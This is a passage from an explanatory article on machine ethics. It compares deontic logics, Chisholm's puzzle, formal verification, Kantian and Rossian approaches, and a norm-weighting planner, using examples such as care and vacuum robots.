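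To stop the explosion, logicians have to weaken some other part of the system. Some stop combining obligations, so that a duty to bring tablets and a duty to bring water no longer imply a duty to bring both. Others restrict inheritance or adopt a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a drawback that all three approaches share. Suppose someone has made conflicting promises about meeting Jones. He also ought to visit Tom and, if he does, give him a letter. None of the weakened logics allows the conclusion that he ought to give Tom the letter, although the conflict has nothing to do with Tom. Newer systems called adaptive logics keep the standard principles except for obligations that conflict.

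A priority order seems a more natural solution for a robot. Kasenberg and Scheutz state it as a principle:

Conflict(φ, ψ) ∧ Oφ < Oψ → P¬φ

If obligations to do φ and ψ conflict and ψ has the higher priority, the robot may leave φ undone. In SDL, permission not to do φ means having no obligation to do it, so a program that stored both the permission and the obligation would contradict itself. It has to withdraw the obligation to do φ or store it as a duty that binds only when nothing more important conflicts with it. Someone must also rank the obligations, and a ranking doesn't resolve conflicts between duties that have equal priority or that nobody can compare. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore add numerical weights and have the robot look for the most important set of norms that it can obey together.

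### Chisholm's puzzle

SDL has a second weakness, which appears even when no two norms seem to conflict. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he doesn't go. The last is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises when someone breaks another obligation.

A hospital robot could easily be in the same position. It ought to deliver a patient's medicine, and it ought to announce the delivery to the ward if it makes one, so that a nurse can be there. If it doesn't deliver, it ought not to announce a delivery, since the nurse would wait for nothing. One afternoon the robot doesn't deliver. With d for delivering and a for announcing, the four statements go into SDL like this:

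| Line | Formula | Meaning or principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Od | The robot ought to deliver |
| 2 | O(d → a) | It ought to be that if the robot delivers, it announces the delivery |
| 3 | ¬d → O¬a | If the robot does not deliver, it ought not to announce a delivery |
| 4 | ¬d | The robot does not deliver |
| 5 | Od → Oa | Distribution, from line 2 |
| 6 | Oa | Modus ponens, from lines 1 and 5 |
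| 7 | O¬a | Modus ponens, from lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O¬a | Consistency, from line 6 |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, although the situation is possible and the rules are sensible. The robot apparently both ought to announce the delivery and ought not to.

The formulas in lines 2 and 3 place the O differently. Writing both in the form of line 2 removes the contradiction, but the third rule then becomes O(¬d → ¬a), which follows from Od alone. The opposite rule, O(¬d → a), also follows from Od, so the formula no longer specifies what the robot should do after a failure.

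If both rules take the form of line 3, the second becomes d → Oa. This follows merely from the fact that the robot doesn't deliver, because propositional logic counts any conditional with a false condition as true. The robot can correctly infer that it ought not to announce a delivery. But it also ought to deliver, and SDL combines the two obligations, so the robot ought to deliver without announcing it, which the second rule was meant to prevent.

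Furbach and colleagues used Hyper to test three versions of a similar puzzle, about a thief who ought to be punished. Hyper showed that one version was inconsistent and that each of the others contained a redundant rule. The researchers preferred the version that puts O after the condition in both rules. Even in that version, the thief is punished in an ideal world where he never stole anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls this kind of result the "pragmatic oddity".

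Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that Chisholm's puzzle is a serious problem for their proposal. Their two requirements describe a robot that always does what it should, and don't cover what should happen after a violation. Even a robot that never failed would need rules for this, because the people working with it would sometimes fail. For example, a hospital robot needs rules for what to do when a nurse has missed a step.

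### Conditional obligations and rules with exceptions

Most logicians now agree that SDL cannot express contrary-to-duty obligations properly. A common repair adds an operator, O(q | p), which means that q is obligatory given p. It is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. The robot's rules become O(a | d) and O(¬a | ¬d). These are consistent because the first concerns the best worlds where the robot delivers and the second concerns the best worlds where it doesn't.

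The difficulty is getting from a conditional obligation to an actual one. There are two plausible inferences:

- Deontic detachment: if the robot ought to deliver, and ought to announce given that it delivers, then it ought to announce.
- Factual detachment: if the robot does not deliver, and ought to keep quiet given that it doesn't, then it ought to keep quiet.

A logic that allows both factual and deontic detachment without restriction brings the contradiction back. If designers keep only deontic detachment, a robot that fails to deliver still has a duty to announce the delivery and never receives the instruction to keep quiet. Many logicians therefore allow factual detachment once the condition is settled and nobody can change it. The designer then has to define "settled". A robot stuck in a lift ten minutes before the deadline may still arrive in time, so it should not abandon its duty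 to deliver yet.

If designers keep only factual detachment, the robot can create duties for itself by deciding to misbehave. In James Forrester's 1984 example, a man is going to kill his mother, and if he kills her, he ought to kill her gently. Similarly, a care robot might have a rule that if it reveals a patient's diagnosis, it ought to do so quietly. If the robot is going to reveal the diagnosis, then by factual detachment it ought to reveal it quietly, and by inheritance it ought to reveal it.

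José Carmo and Andrew Jones tried to avoid the problem by separating ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, the robot ought to deliver and announce the delivery, but once it has decided not to deliver, its actual obligation is to keep quiet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an agent could then escape an inconvenient duty simply by deciding not to perform it. The objection is especially strong for robots, whose planners can change plans many times a minute.

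Another repair uses defeasible rules, which hold unless there is information to the contrary. Daniel Bonevac proposed a conditional that means roughly "if p, then normally q". In his system, rules triggered by the facts take precedence over duties derived from other duties. The robot that hasn't delivered therefore derives the duty to keep quiet and does not derive the duty to announce. People use rules in much the same way, and a designer does not have to list every exception in advance.

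A robot using defeasible rules may have to withdraw its proof that an act is permitted when it learns something new, whereas in SDL adding facts never cancels a conclusion. Defeasible rules can also make a broken duty indistinguishable from an overridden one if the logic removes the original duty in both cases. If an emergency overrides a delivery, the robot has done nothing wrong, but if it simply fails to deliver, it has broken a duty and should report the failure.

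### What verification establishes

The proofs so far concern a set of rules. Dennis, Fisher and various co-workers have worked on proofs about the program that applies the rules, using formal verification as they did in the test case of the person and the hole. The main technique, model checking, usually checks a model of the program, but *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes a tool called AJPF that checks the program itself.

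This is feasible only if the robot's decision-making component has a clear structure. Dennis and Fisher use belief-desire-intention agents, programs that explicitly represent their beliefs, their goals and the plans they have committed to. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applied the approach to an agent called Ethan. Dennis and Fisher later explained that Ethan treats its ordinary behaviour as ethical because engineers have already tested or verified it. In an unusual situation, a separate planning system proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it affects. Ethan then ranks the plans using an ethical policy written for that context.

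The researchers used model checking to prove that Ethan chooses a plan that violates a principle only when every other available plan is worse. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes such work as an advance on systems that can only classify a choice as ethical or not, but still calls verifying ethical decisions an open challenge. Ethan also avoids normative explosion because it compares plans instead of deriving conclusions from conflicting obligations.

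A similar agent might control the hospital robot on a day when the lift is out of order. One plan takes the medicine through a patient's bedroom and invades her privacy, and the other takes a longer route and delivers a critical dose late. If the policy ranks late critical doses as worse, a successful verification shows that the agent will choose the bedroom route whenever the plans are labelled this way. But the labels come from a planning system that the researchers consider hard to verify. If that system fails to recognise the bedroom or labels a critical dose as routine, the agent may choose the wrong plan even though the proof still holds.

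Fisher (2015) stated this limit in a talk on verifying autonomous systems: by verifying the agent, "we verify not what system does, but what it tries to do and why". The verification replaces the sensors and motors with simplified versions. The proof is still useful after an accident, because investigators who trust it can rule out a bad choice by the agent and look for a faulty sensor, motor or rule.

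Other researchers are extending what they can check. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Ghosh and Smith classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then use model checking to examine how an unmanned aircraft behaves as its surroundings change. *Formal Raising* itself proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development. These methods can catch more mistakes in how a system follows its rules, but people must supply the rules.

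A consistency check can detect some bad rulebooks, such as one with two contradictory promises, but a consistent rulebook may still require terrible acts. Code J\* contains no contradiction, yet robots verified to follow it would end one patient's life support and delay the other's painkiller. Bringsjord and colleagues left the choice of code to human overseers. They also recommended against deploying robots in life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can first state the governing principles in clear English.

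## Absolute duties and duties that can be outweighed

A theorem prover can check whether a robot follows its ethical code, but people have to choose the code. One approach to choosing it comes from Immanuel Kant, who tried to derive every duty from a single principle, the categorical imperative. Under this approach, no benefit can justify breaking a duty. The other comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought people have several basic duties, any of which can be outweighed by another.

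Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, describe a robot called Jonas that looks after Mr Smith, an elderly man with a weak heart who resists exercise and healthy food. Jonas considers telling him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The story is false, but if Mr Smith believes it, he will exercise every day and eat better. Wächter and Lindner studied how much people would blame the robot for telling the lie or for not telling it. Not all tests inspired by Kant forbid this lie.

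### The generalisation test

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) use a four-step argument to derive rules for machines from the idea of acting for a reason.

1. Every action rests on reasons. A sneeze only has causes, but a thief also has considerations that she takes to justify the theft.
2. An action therefore has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", which Hooker and Kim call an action plan. The list of reasons must be complete, so that the agent acts whenever all of them apply.
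3. Whether a reason justifies an action cannot depend on who has the reason. If it justifies the action for one person, it justifies it for everyone in the same position.
4. Choosing a plan for oneself therefore amounts to choosing it for everyone. The agent must be able to believe, without being irrational, that her reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted on them.

In symbols, agent a may adopt the plan "if C, do A" only if:

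◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". The part after ∀x means that everyone adopts the plan. In Hooker and Kim's example, a shopper steals a watch because she wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would lock its watches under glass and she could no longer get away with it. The theft fails the test because she cannot rationally believe that her reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them.

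Hooker and Kim treat the programmer, not the machine, as the moral agent. She must be able to justify the rules she writes into it. Suppose she programs Jonas, a care robot, to tell a patient who neglects his health a false story if it would make him look after himself. If every care robot had this rule, patients would hear about it and stop believing what robots told them. The stories would no longer work, so she could not justify the rule.

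This verdict depends on the prediction that patients would stop believing the stories if many robots told them. People with severe memory loss might keep believing them, and the test would then allow robots to lie to those people.

### The autonomy principle

Hooker and Kim derive a second test from the same premises. If each agent chooses for everyone, their plans must be compatible. A plan that stops others from carrying out theirs makes the set of plans inconsistent, which Hooker and Kim consider irrational and therefore wrong.

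An agent's plan violates another person's autonomy when the agent has to believe that the conditions of both their plans could hold at once and that the agent's action would prevent the other person's. Suppose a pedestrian plans to cross the road when no cars are coming. Pulling her back from an empty road violates her autonomy, but pulling her out of the path of a car she has not noticed does not, because she never planned to cross in front of one. Interfering with someone under conditions she has agreed to does not violate her autonomy either, because she has no rational plan that the interference would obstruct.

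Mr Smith might plan to skip his exercises as long as nobody else suffers for it. Nobody will, so his condition is met, but the lie stops him from acting on his plan by making him think that somebody will suffer. If deception counts as interference, the lie violates his autonomy.

But perhaps Mr Smith has no such plan and never gets round to exercising. Hooker and Kim hold that behaviour without a coherent rationale is not action, so interfering with it does not violate autonomy, although it may be wrong for another reason. This is worrying for a care robot, because confused and wavering patients are often the easiest to manipulate. Hooker and Kim also leave "interference" undefined. Two shoppers who both plan to buy the last loaf get in each other's way, but presumably neither wrongs the other.

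Among the plans that pass both tests, the agent should choose one that she can rationally believe will produce the most utility. The duties remain absolute because a plan that fails either test is rejected, however much good it would do.

### Using people merely as means

Kant stated the categorical imperative in several ways. The generalisation test is close to his first formulation, about universal laws. His second forbids treating anyone merely as a means and not also as an end. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned it into a program within HERA, a software library for ethical reasoning in robots. The user describes a situation in a file that lists the possible actions, their consequences, the people each one affects for better or worse, and the goals of each action. HERA then applies three definitions:

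- An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals is good for that person and none is bad for them.
- An action treats a person as a means if it, or something it causes, affects that person and is also a cause of the goal. A cause here is anything without which the goal would not have come about.
- An action is permitted if it treats everyone it uses as a means as an end too.

In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will please Celia. HERA forbids the gift, although it makes both women happy and harms nobody, because Alice's happiness is a means to Bob's goal but not part of it.

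Lindner and Bentzen also offer a stricter version, in which a person counts as a means if any direct consequence of the action affects them. The two versions give different results for the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. The one person is not a means under the first version, because the five would be saved even if he survived. HERA forbids pulling the lever under the stricter version, because he counts as a means and no goal of the action is good for him. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of version to whoever builds the model.

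An engineer could represent Jonas's lie in HERA as an action that is bad for Mr Smith but improves his health, which is the goal and is good for him. Jonas uses him as a means but also treats him as an end, so HERA permits the lie. It permits amputating a man's leg to save his life for the same reason. It is surprising that a Kantian program permits the lie, since Kant used a false promise as one of his own examples of wrongdoing. But HERA's definitions don't count falsehood against an action. HERA does forbid the false promise, in which Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and intends to keep the money, but only because Bob uses Alice as a means and his goal harms her without doing her any good.

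The full procedure may even require Jonas to lie. Lindner and Bentzen noticed that their rule allows a person to walk past someone who is drowning, because ignoring people does not count as using them. They added a "meritorious principle", which requires choosing, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. In their model, refusing to rescue has no goal. If an engineer likewise gives no goal to staying silent, lying benefits one person and silence benefits nobody, so Jonas should lie.

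*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) objects that this approach relies on an informal, subjective notion of what affects someone. It returns to Kant's first formulation of the categorical imperative and uses causal laws with exceptions to test whether an action would still be effective if everyone did it.

### The doctrine of double effect

In its usual form, the doctrine of double effect permits an act with both good and bad effects if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad. A standard example is a doctor who gives a dying patient a strong painkiller that may shorten his life. Lindner and Bentzen cite two earlier formalisations of the doctrine, one by Bentzen for social robots and one by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord.

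Taken strictly, the doctrine never allows a harmful means, so the Kantian rule is sometimes more permissive, as Lindner and Bentzen point out. The doctrine allows Bob's flowers because nobody is harmed. It forbids Jonas's lie if being deceived harms Mr Smith, since the deception is what gets him to exercise.

### Why the description matters

Each of these verdicts can change when someone describes the case differently.

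| Test | Verdict on the lie | A description that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Forbidden | The rule covers only patients in Mr Smith's exact position, who are too few for word to spread |
| Autonomy | Forbidden, if deception is interference | Mr Smith has no settled plan, or agreed to such stories beforehand |
| Merely as a means (HERA) | Permitted | The goal is to please Mr Smith's daughter, and his health is only a step towards it |
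| Double effect | Forbidden | The model does not record being deceived as a harm |

For the generalisation test, Hooker and Kim require the most general description of why an agent acts that is still true to the agent's reasoning. Suppose an ambulance driver with no emergency to attend uses his siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss, the traffic is heavy and he can get away with it. Few drivers are ever in that position, so he could still get away with it if all of them did the same. But if he would also use the siren to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that he needs to be on time for something important. If every driver acted on that reason, the city would crack down, so his plan fails.

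This works for the driver because how he would behave in other situations reveals his reason. A robot's code can be as narrow as its programmer likes, and a rule written only for Mr Smith applies to no one else. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent, so they could reply that her reason is general if she would write the same rule for any stubborn patient. That reply is sensible, but nobody can confirm it by reading the program. Hooker and Kim accept that people still have to identify the general plans before anyone can test them.

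HERA is easier to manipulate. If the modeller adds Alice's happiness to Bob's list of goals, the gift becomes permissible, though Bob's action and its results are the same. Kant might accept this for a person, because he cared about why people act, but a robot's listed goals are whatever an engineer typed into a file and may not explain its behaviour. Engineers could guard against this by checking the list against what the robot does. For example, if Jonas would tell the same lie when exercise could not help Mr Smith, then Mr Smith's health is not really the goal.

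### Ross's duties and a learned order of priority

Ross's theory lets several considerations count at once, so it does not need a single description of the robot's reason. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) lists his seven duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. Ross called them prima facie duties, meaning that each one binds unless another duty in the same situation outweighs it. A follower of Ross would weigh the good that Jonas's lie does against the wrong of deceiving Mr Smith.

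Ross did not explain how to weigh duties against each other, beyond telling people to use their intuition. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* warns that people tend to stress whichever duty lets them justify what serves their own interests. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, proposed learning an order of priority among duties from cases on which ethicists agree.

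Their first such system, MedEthEx, advises health workers when a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment. The worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An expert scores each option on three duties.

| Score | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Likely to prevent severe harm | Likely to improve the patient's life significantly | Accepts a decision that the worker believes is fully autonomous |
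| +1 | Likely to prevent some harm | Likely to improve it somewhat | Accepts a decision that the worker believes is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | No likely effect on harm | Neither option is likely to improve it | Not used |
| −1 | Likely to cause some avoidable harm | The other option would have improved it somewhat | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | Likely to cause severe avoidable harm | The other option would have improved it significantly | Not used |

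A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. The autonomy column stops at −1 because the worker never forces treatment on anyone.

The system learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for a rule that covers all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. The Andersons gave it four of the 18 possible cases, plus the same four with the right and wrong options swapped. The resulting rule also covered the other 14. Under this rule, the worker should challenge a refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any avoidable harm or deprive the patient of a major benefit.

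*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general tool and shows step by step how it learns. In one example, a car can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the ethicist decides that the car should not intervene. Both options score the same for preventing a collision and staying in lane, but not intervening scores 2 points higher for the driver's autonomy. GenEth starts with a rule that accepts every choice and tightens it just enough to exclude the wrong one. The resulting rule accepts an option unless it is 2 points worse than the alternative for autonomy.

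In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. Taking over is 2 points better for staying in lane but 2 points worse for autonomy, so the current rule gives the wrong answer. GenEth adds a second clause, under which an option is also acceptable if it is at least 1 point better for staying in lane. It also narrows the first clause to exclude options that are 2 points worse for staying in lane. If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to change a verdict, name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale.

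### A patient refuses a dose

Suppose a doctor has prescribed a tablet that would make a patient slightly more comfortable. A robot reminds him at the right time, and he says he doesn't want it. Hooker and Kim use this example, which comes from the Andersons, and give these scores for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy:

- Notify the overseer: (0, 1, −2)
- Do not notify: (0, −1, 2)

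Keeping quiet is 2 points worse for doing good and 4 points better for autonomy. The learned rule recommends a challenge only if the refusal is not fully autonomous, and this refusal is fully autonomous. Even if it were not, the rule would not recommend a challenge, because keeping quiet would cause no harm and lose only a minor benefit. The robot therefore does not notify anyone. The −2 is lower than MedEthEx's scale allows, but −1 would give the same answer.

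Now suppose missing the dose would cause some harm, so keeping quiet scores −1 in the first position. If the patient refuses because he is in pain or frightened, his decision is not fully autonomous, and the rule requires the robot to notify. If he has thought it through, the rule still requires the robot to accept his decision.

The Andersons' rule uses alternative clauses with thresholds, unlike planners that attach a weight to each norm. In one of the four training cases, a man refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it. Accepting his refusal scores −2 for harm and +2 for autonomy, a total of 0. Trying again to persuade him presumably scores +2 and −1, a total of 1. A program that simply added these scores would press him to change his mind, but the ethicists thought the worker should accept his decision. Giving autonomy more weight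 would fix this case, but the Andersons report a formal proof that no simple set of weights can capture the relationships between the duties.

### On a physical robot

By 2010 the Andersons had programmed a learned rule into a Nao, the small humanoid that Vanderelst and Winfield also used. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* explains that an overseer, usually a doctor, tells the robot when a dose is due, how much harm missing it could cause, how much good taking it could do, and how long each effect would take. The robot can walk to the patient, bring the medicine, talk to him, and email the overseer if necessary.

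The robot recalculates its scores as time passes. In an example from *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a dose is an hour late and the delay is harmless. Reminding the patient scores (0, 0, −1) and waiting scores (0, 0, 2), so the robot waits. The score for reminding later rises to (1, 1, −1) and eventually to (2, 2, −1), at which point the robot reminds the patient. The paper adds the three numbers to reach these decisions, which simplifies the Andersons' method.

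The Andersons' description of the robot's rule also omits the condition that the patient's refusal must be less than fully autonomous. As described, the robot should challenge any refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously reduce the patient's welfare. MedEthEx would accept the religious man's decision about his antibiotic, but this robot would report it. This difference can be defended, because a robot is badly placed to judge whether someone is acting freely and a doctor who receives the email can find out. But the change gives patients less control, and the ethicists' verdict on the antibiotic cannot be used to justify it.

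Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, gave a Nao six possible actions and seven duties. At one moment in their example, three of the duties (avoiding harm, avoiding a lack of interaction, and preventing immobility) score 0 for every action. These are the other scores:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good | Respect autonomy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
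| Charge the battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The robot's rule selects the reminder. The design does not use the sums, which would not have identified a single action anyway, because three actions tie at −1. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report running the approach on a simulated and a real robot in elder care.

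The other approaches have been used less on robots. MedEthEx only gives advice, and Hooker and Kim did not build a system. HERA's developers are designing software for Immanuel, a 3D-printed robot head that can nod, move its eyes and speak. In Wächter and Lindner's study, Immanuel told 30 students about Jonas and other robots, but an experimenter sitting behind each student controlled the conversation using recorded lines, so HERA made no decisions.

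### Can ethicists' verdicts support a robot's rules?

The Andersons tested GenEth's rules by comparing them with ethicists' answers to 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists gave 140 answers, of which 123 (88%) matched the system's. This figure overstates the system's performance, because about 60% of the questions were cases the system had trained on, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 answers out of 112, or 85%. Most of the ethicists agreed with the system on every question. Disagreement was most common on the questions about refused treatment.

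Hooker and Kim object to using such verdicts at all. They point to experiments suggesting that irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions, and they argue that professional ethicists are no more reliable than other people. They acknowledge in a footnote that their evidence for the second claim is indirect, because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not study their intuitions. They also argue that human intuition is a strange foundation for ethical machines, since a major reason for building them is to avoid human error.

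The Andersons say that machines should not make decisions in cases where ethicists disagree. But as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, not acting is itself a moral choice. If a robot stays silent about a refused dose because ethicists are divided, it is in effect doing what those who favour silence recommend.

Hooker and Kim also argue that the Andersons have no adequate notion of autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 shareholders gain one point each, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to rule the plan out. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough, but the wrong done to the manager should not depend on how many people profit from it.

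The Andersons have a good reply to the objection about adding scores, because their system doesn't add them. If ethicists supplied a few cases like the manager's, the system could learn a rule that no benefit justifies violating autonomy beyond a certain limit. But it would then reach the right answer only because the ethicists had already reached it, and it would have no account of what autonomy is or why the shareholders' gains don't justify the plan.

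*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* objects from the opposite side, arguing that a robot with enough information should eventually work out which actions make people sufficiently happy, and use duties as rules of thumb when time or information is short. Autonomy would matter because feeling in control is part of a good life, and the robot could override it in the rare cases where welfare required it. The paper accepts, though, that this robot would have to start from the same expert judgements as the Andersons' robot.

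Hooker and Kim's analysis of the refused dose shows how hard it is to avoid relying on intuition. They deny that notifying the overseer violates the patient's autonomy, because it doesn't stop him from doing anything he planned to do. He may not want the overseer to know, but in their view a preference is not an action plan. They assume that notifying passes the generalisation test and does slightly more good, so their principles favour it. The Andersons reached the opposite verdict.

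The answer changes if the institution withdraws privileges from patients who miss doses. Notifying would then interfere with a patient's plan to skip the tablet and use those privileges, unless he had given informed consent when he arrived. For Hooker and Kim, consent requires that he understood the consequences and had realistic alternatives, so signing a pile of forms is not enough.

Many people would say that reporting the patient against his wishes wrongs him even if he loses no privileges, because the medical information is his. Hooker and Kim could reply that this concerns privacy, not autonomy, or that a robot that had promised secrecy would fail the generalisation test by breaking its word. But their premises about reasons do not establish that autonomy covers only what people plan to do. Anyone deciding whether to accept that definition will probably consider what it implies in cases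 like this one, and will need intuitions to judge those implications.

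## Choosing which norm to break when all cannot be kept

In Asimov's short story *Runaround* (1942), two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. Hours later they find it circling the selenium pool because two of Asimov's laws conflict. The Second Law requires Speedy to obey the order, and the Third requires it to protect itself from a corrosive gas near the pool. Each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain. The engineers gave the order casually, so its potential is weak, and the makers strengthened the Third Law because Speedy was expensive. Speedy circles at the distance from the pool where the two potentials balance.

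Asimov's laws are listed in a strict ranking, in which obedience always takes priority over self-protection. In the story, though, the two lower laws act like weights that can balance each other. The engineers try releasing more gas, but this only moves the point of balance. Then one of them walks out into the deadly sunlight, and the First Law breaks the deadlock because neither of the other laws can outweigh it. Designers of real systems still use both weights and rankings to settle conflicts between norms.

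Speedy gets stuck because its brain compares the two laws only at the robot's current location. If it compared whole courses of action, it would rank circling forever below giving up and going home, since both leave the order unfulfilled but circling also exposes the robot to the gas. Kasenberg and Scheutz built a planner that makes this kind of comparison.

### Keeping and suspending norms

The planner stores each norm as a weight and a formula. The weight is a positive number for the norm's importance. The formula is in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). Kasenberg and Scheutz's example is a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with one person. Its norms, slightly simplified, are these:

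| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Do not talk to a person who is speaking | G (¬robotTalks U ¬personTalks) | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | G ¬personInjured | 40,000 |

A Markov decision process (MDP) models the robot's surroundings. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities that an action will lead from one state to another. Labels on each state record which basic statements, such as roomsClean, are true there. MDPs usually include rewards, but this one has none, so only the norms determine what the robot does.

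Software turns each formula into an automaton, a simple program that reads the labels one step at a time and tracks whether the norm still holds. An earlier method by Ding and co-workers combined an automaton with an MDP to find the behaviour most likely to satisfy a formula. That method fails when norms conflict, because the probability of satisfying all of them is zero whatever the robot does. A robot that injures somebody then scores the same as one that leaves crumbs on the floor.

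Kasenberg and Scheutz have the robot choose, at every step, both a physical action and whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends a norm, the automaton for that norm skips the step and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Without this option, a single dirty floor would make "the rooms are always clean" permanently false. The robot can instead incur the penalty for each dirty step and then go back to following the norm.

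The violation cost of a course of action is the sum of these payments:

W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + γ³W₃ + …

Here Wₜ is the total weight of the norms the robot suspends at step t. The discount factor γ (0.99 in the experiments) makes later violations count for less.

The planner looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected violation cost. Before the robot moves, the planner finds groups of states where the robot could remain indefinitely while satisfying every norm it has not suspended. It then works out the lowest cost within each group and the lowest-cost way to reach one of the groups from any other state. As the robot acts, it revises its earlier choices about which norms to count as suspended, so that it can respond sensibly to bad luck. Normative explosion does not arise, because the planner never derives conclusions from the conflicting norms.

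### The vacuum robot's decisions

Kasenberg and Scheutz ran the planner in four simulated scenarios. In the simplest, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it can't fully satisfy. The person makes a mess with probability 0.2 at each step, and the robot's battery runs down. The robot vacuums for as long as it can and then recharges, because a flat battery would force it to suspend the norm forever.

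The other three scenarios involve conflicts between norms. These are the costs of the main options:

| Scenario | Option | Calculation | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | Wait for it to dry | 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² | 2.97 |
| Puddle | Vacuum it | 200 × 1 | 200 |
| Broken glass | Ignore it for one step | 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 | 5,001 |
| Broken glass | Vacuum it | 200 × 1 | 200 |
| Broken glass, person on the phone | Warn the person and leave the glass | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) | 103.96 |
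| Broken glass, person on the phone | Vacuum it | 200 × 1 | 200 |

The puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot goes and cleans it.

The broken glass stays where it is and injures the person each time they enter the room. The chance that they enter and are injured is 0.125 per step, so ignoring the glass carries a penalty of at least 5,001. The robot therefore vacuums it up despite the resulting damage.

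In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who can then enter the room safely. It interrupts their phone call to do so and never cleans up the glass. Reaching the person takes one step, and there is a 0.8 probability that they will still be on the phone, so the interruption adds an expected penalty of 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor adds 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

This last decision makes sense only because the model contains just one person, and a warning makes that person safe. In a real home, a visitor who had not heard the warning could still step on the glass.

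### The effect of discounting

Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is "debatable" whether a wrong should count for less because it happens later. They discount later violations because otherwise any norm the robot suspended forever would carry an infinite penalty, and the planner could not compare two such norms. The alternatives they consider also have problems. A planner that stops counting after a fixed number of steps ignores everything after that, and one that uses the average penalty per step over an endless future gives no weight to temporary violations.

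They report results only for γ = 0.99. A new calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how much depends on that number. If γ is 0.995, warning the person and leaving the glass costs:

5 × 0.995 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.995) = 3.98 + 200 = 203.98

The penalty for vacuuming is still 200, so the robot would now damage itself to remove the glass. Its choice switches at a γ of about 0.9949, although the norms, weights and situation are unchanged. An engineer might well choose the discount factor for technical reasons, such as making the computation finish sooner, without realising that it also determines the robot's moral choice.

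Discounting can also reverse the order of the most important norms. By the same arithmetic, an injury that is certain to happen 530 steps from now carries a penalty of 40,000 × 0.99⁵³⁰, or about 194. If the robot could prevent it only by damaging itself immediately, which carries a penalty of 200, it would let the injury happen.

### What the planner needs

The time and memory the planner needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm can be kept or suspended, so n norms give 2ⁿ combinations, which is 16 for the vacuum robot's four norms and more than a million for 20 norms. The planner must consider each physical action with every combination, and every automaton multiplies the number of states. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest working out in advance which norms are likely to be relevant, but leave this for later research.

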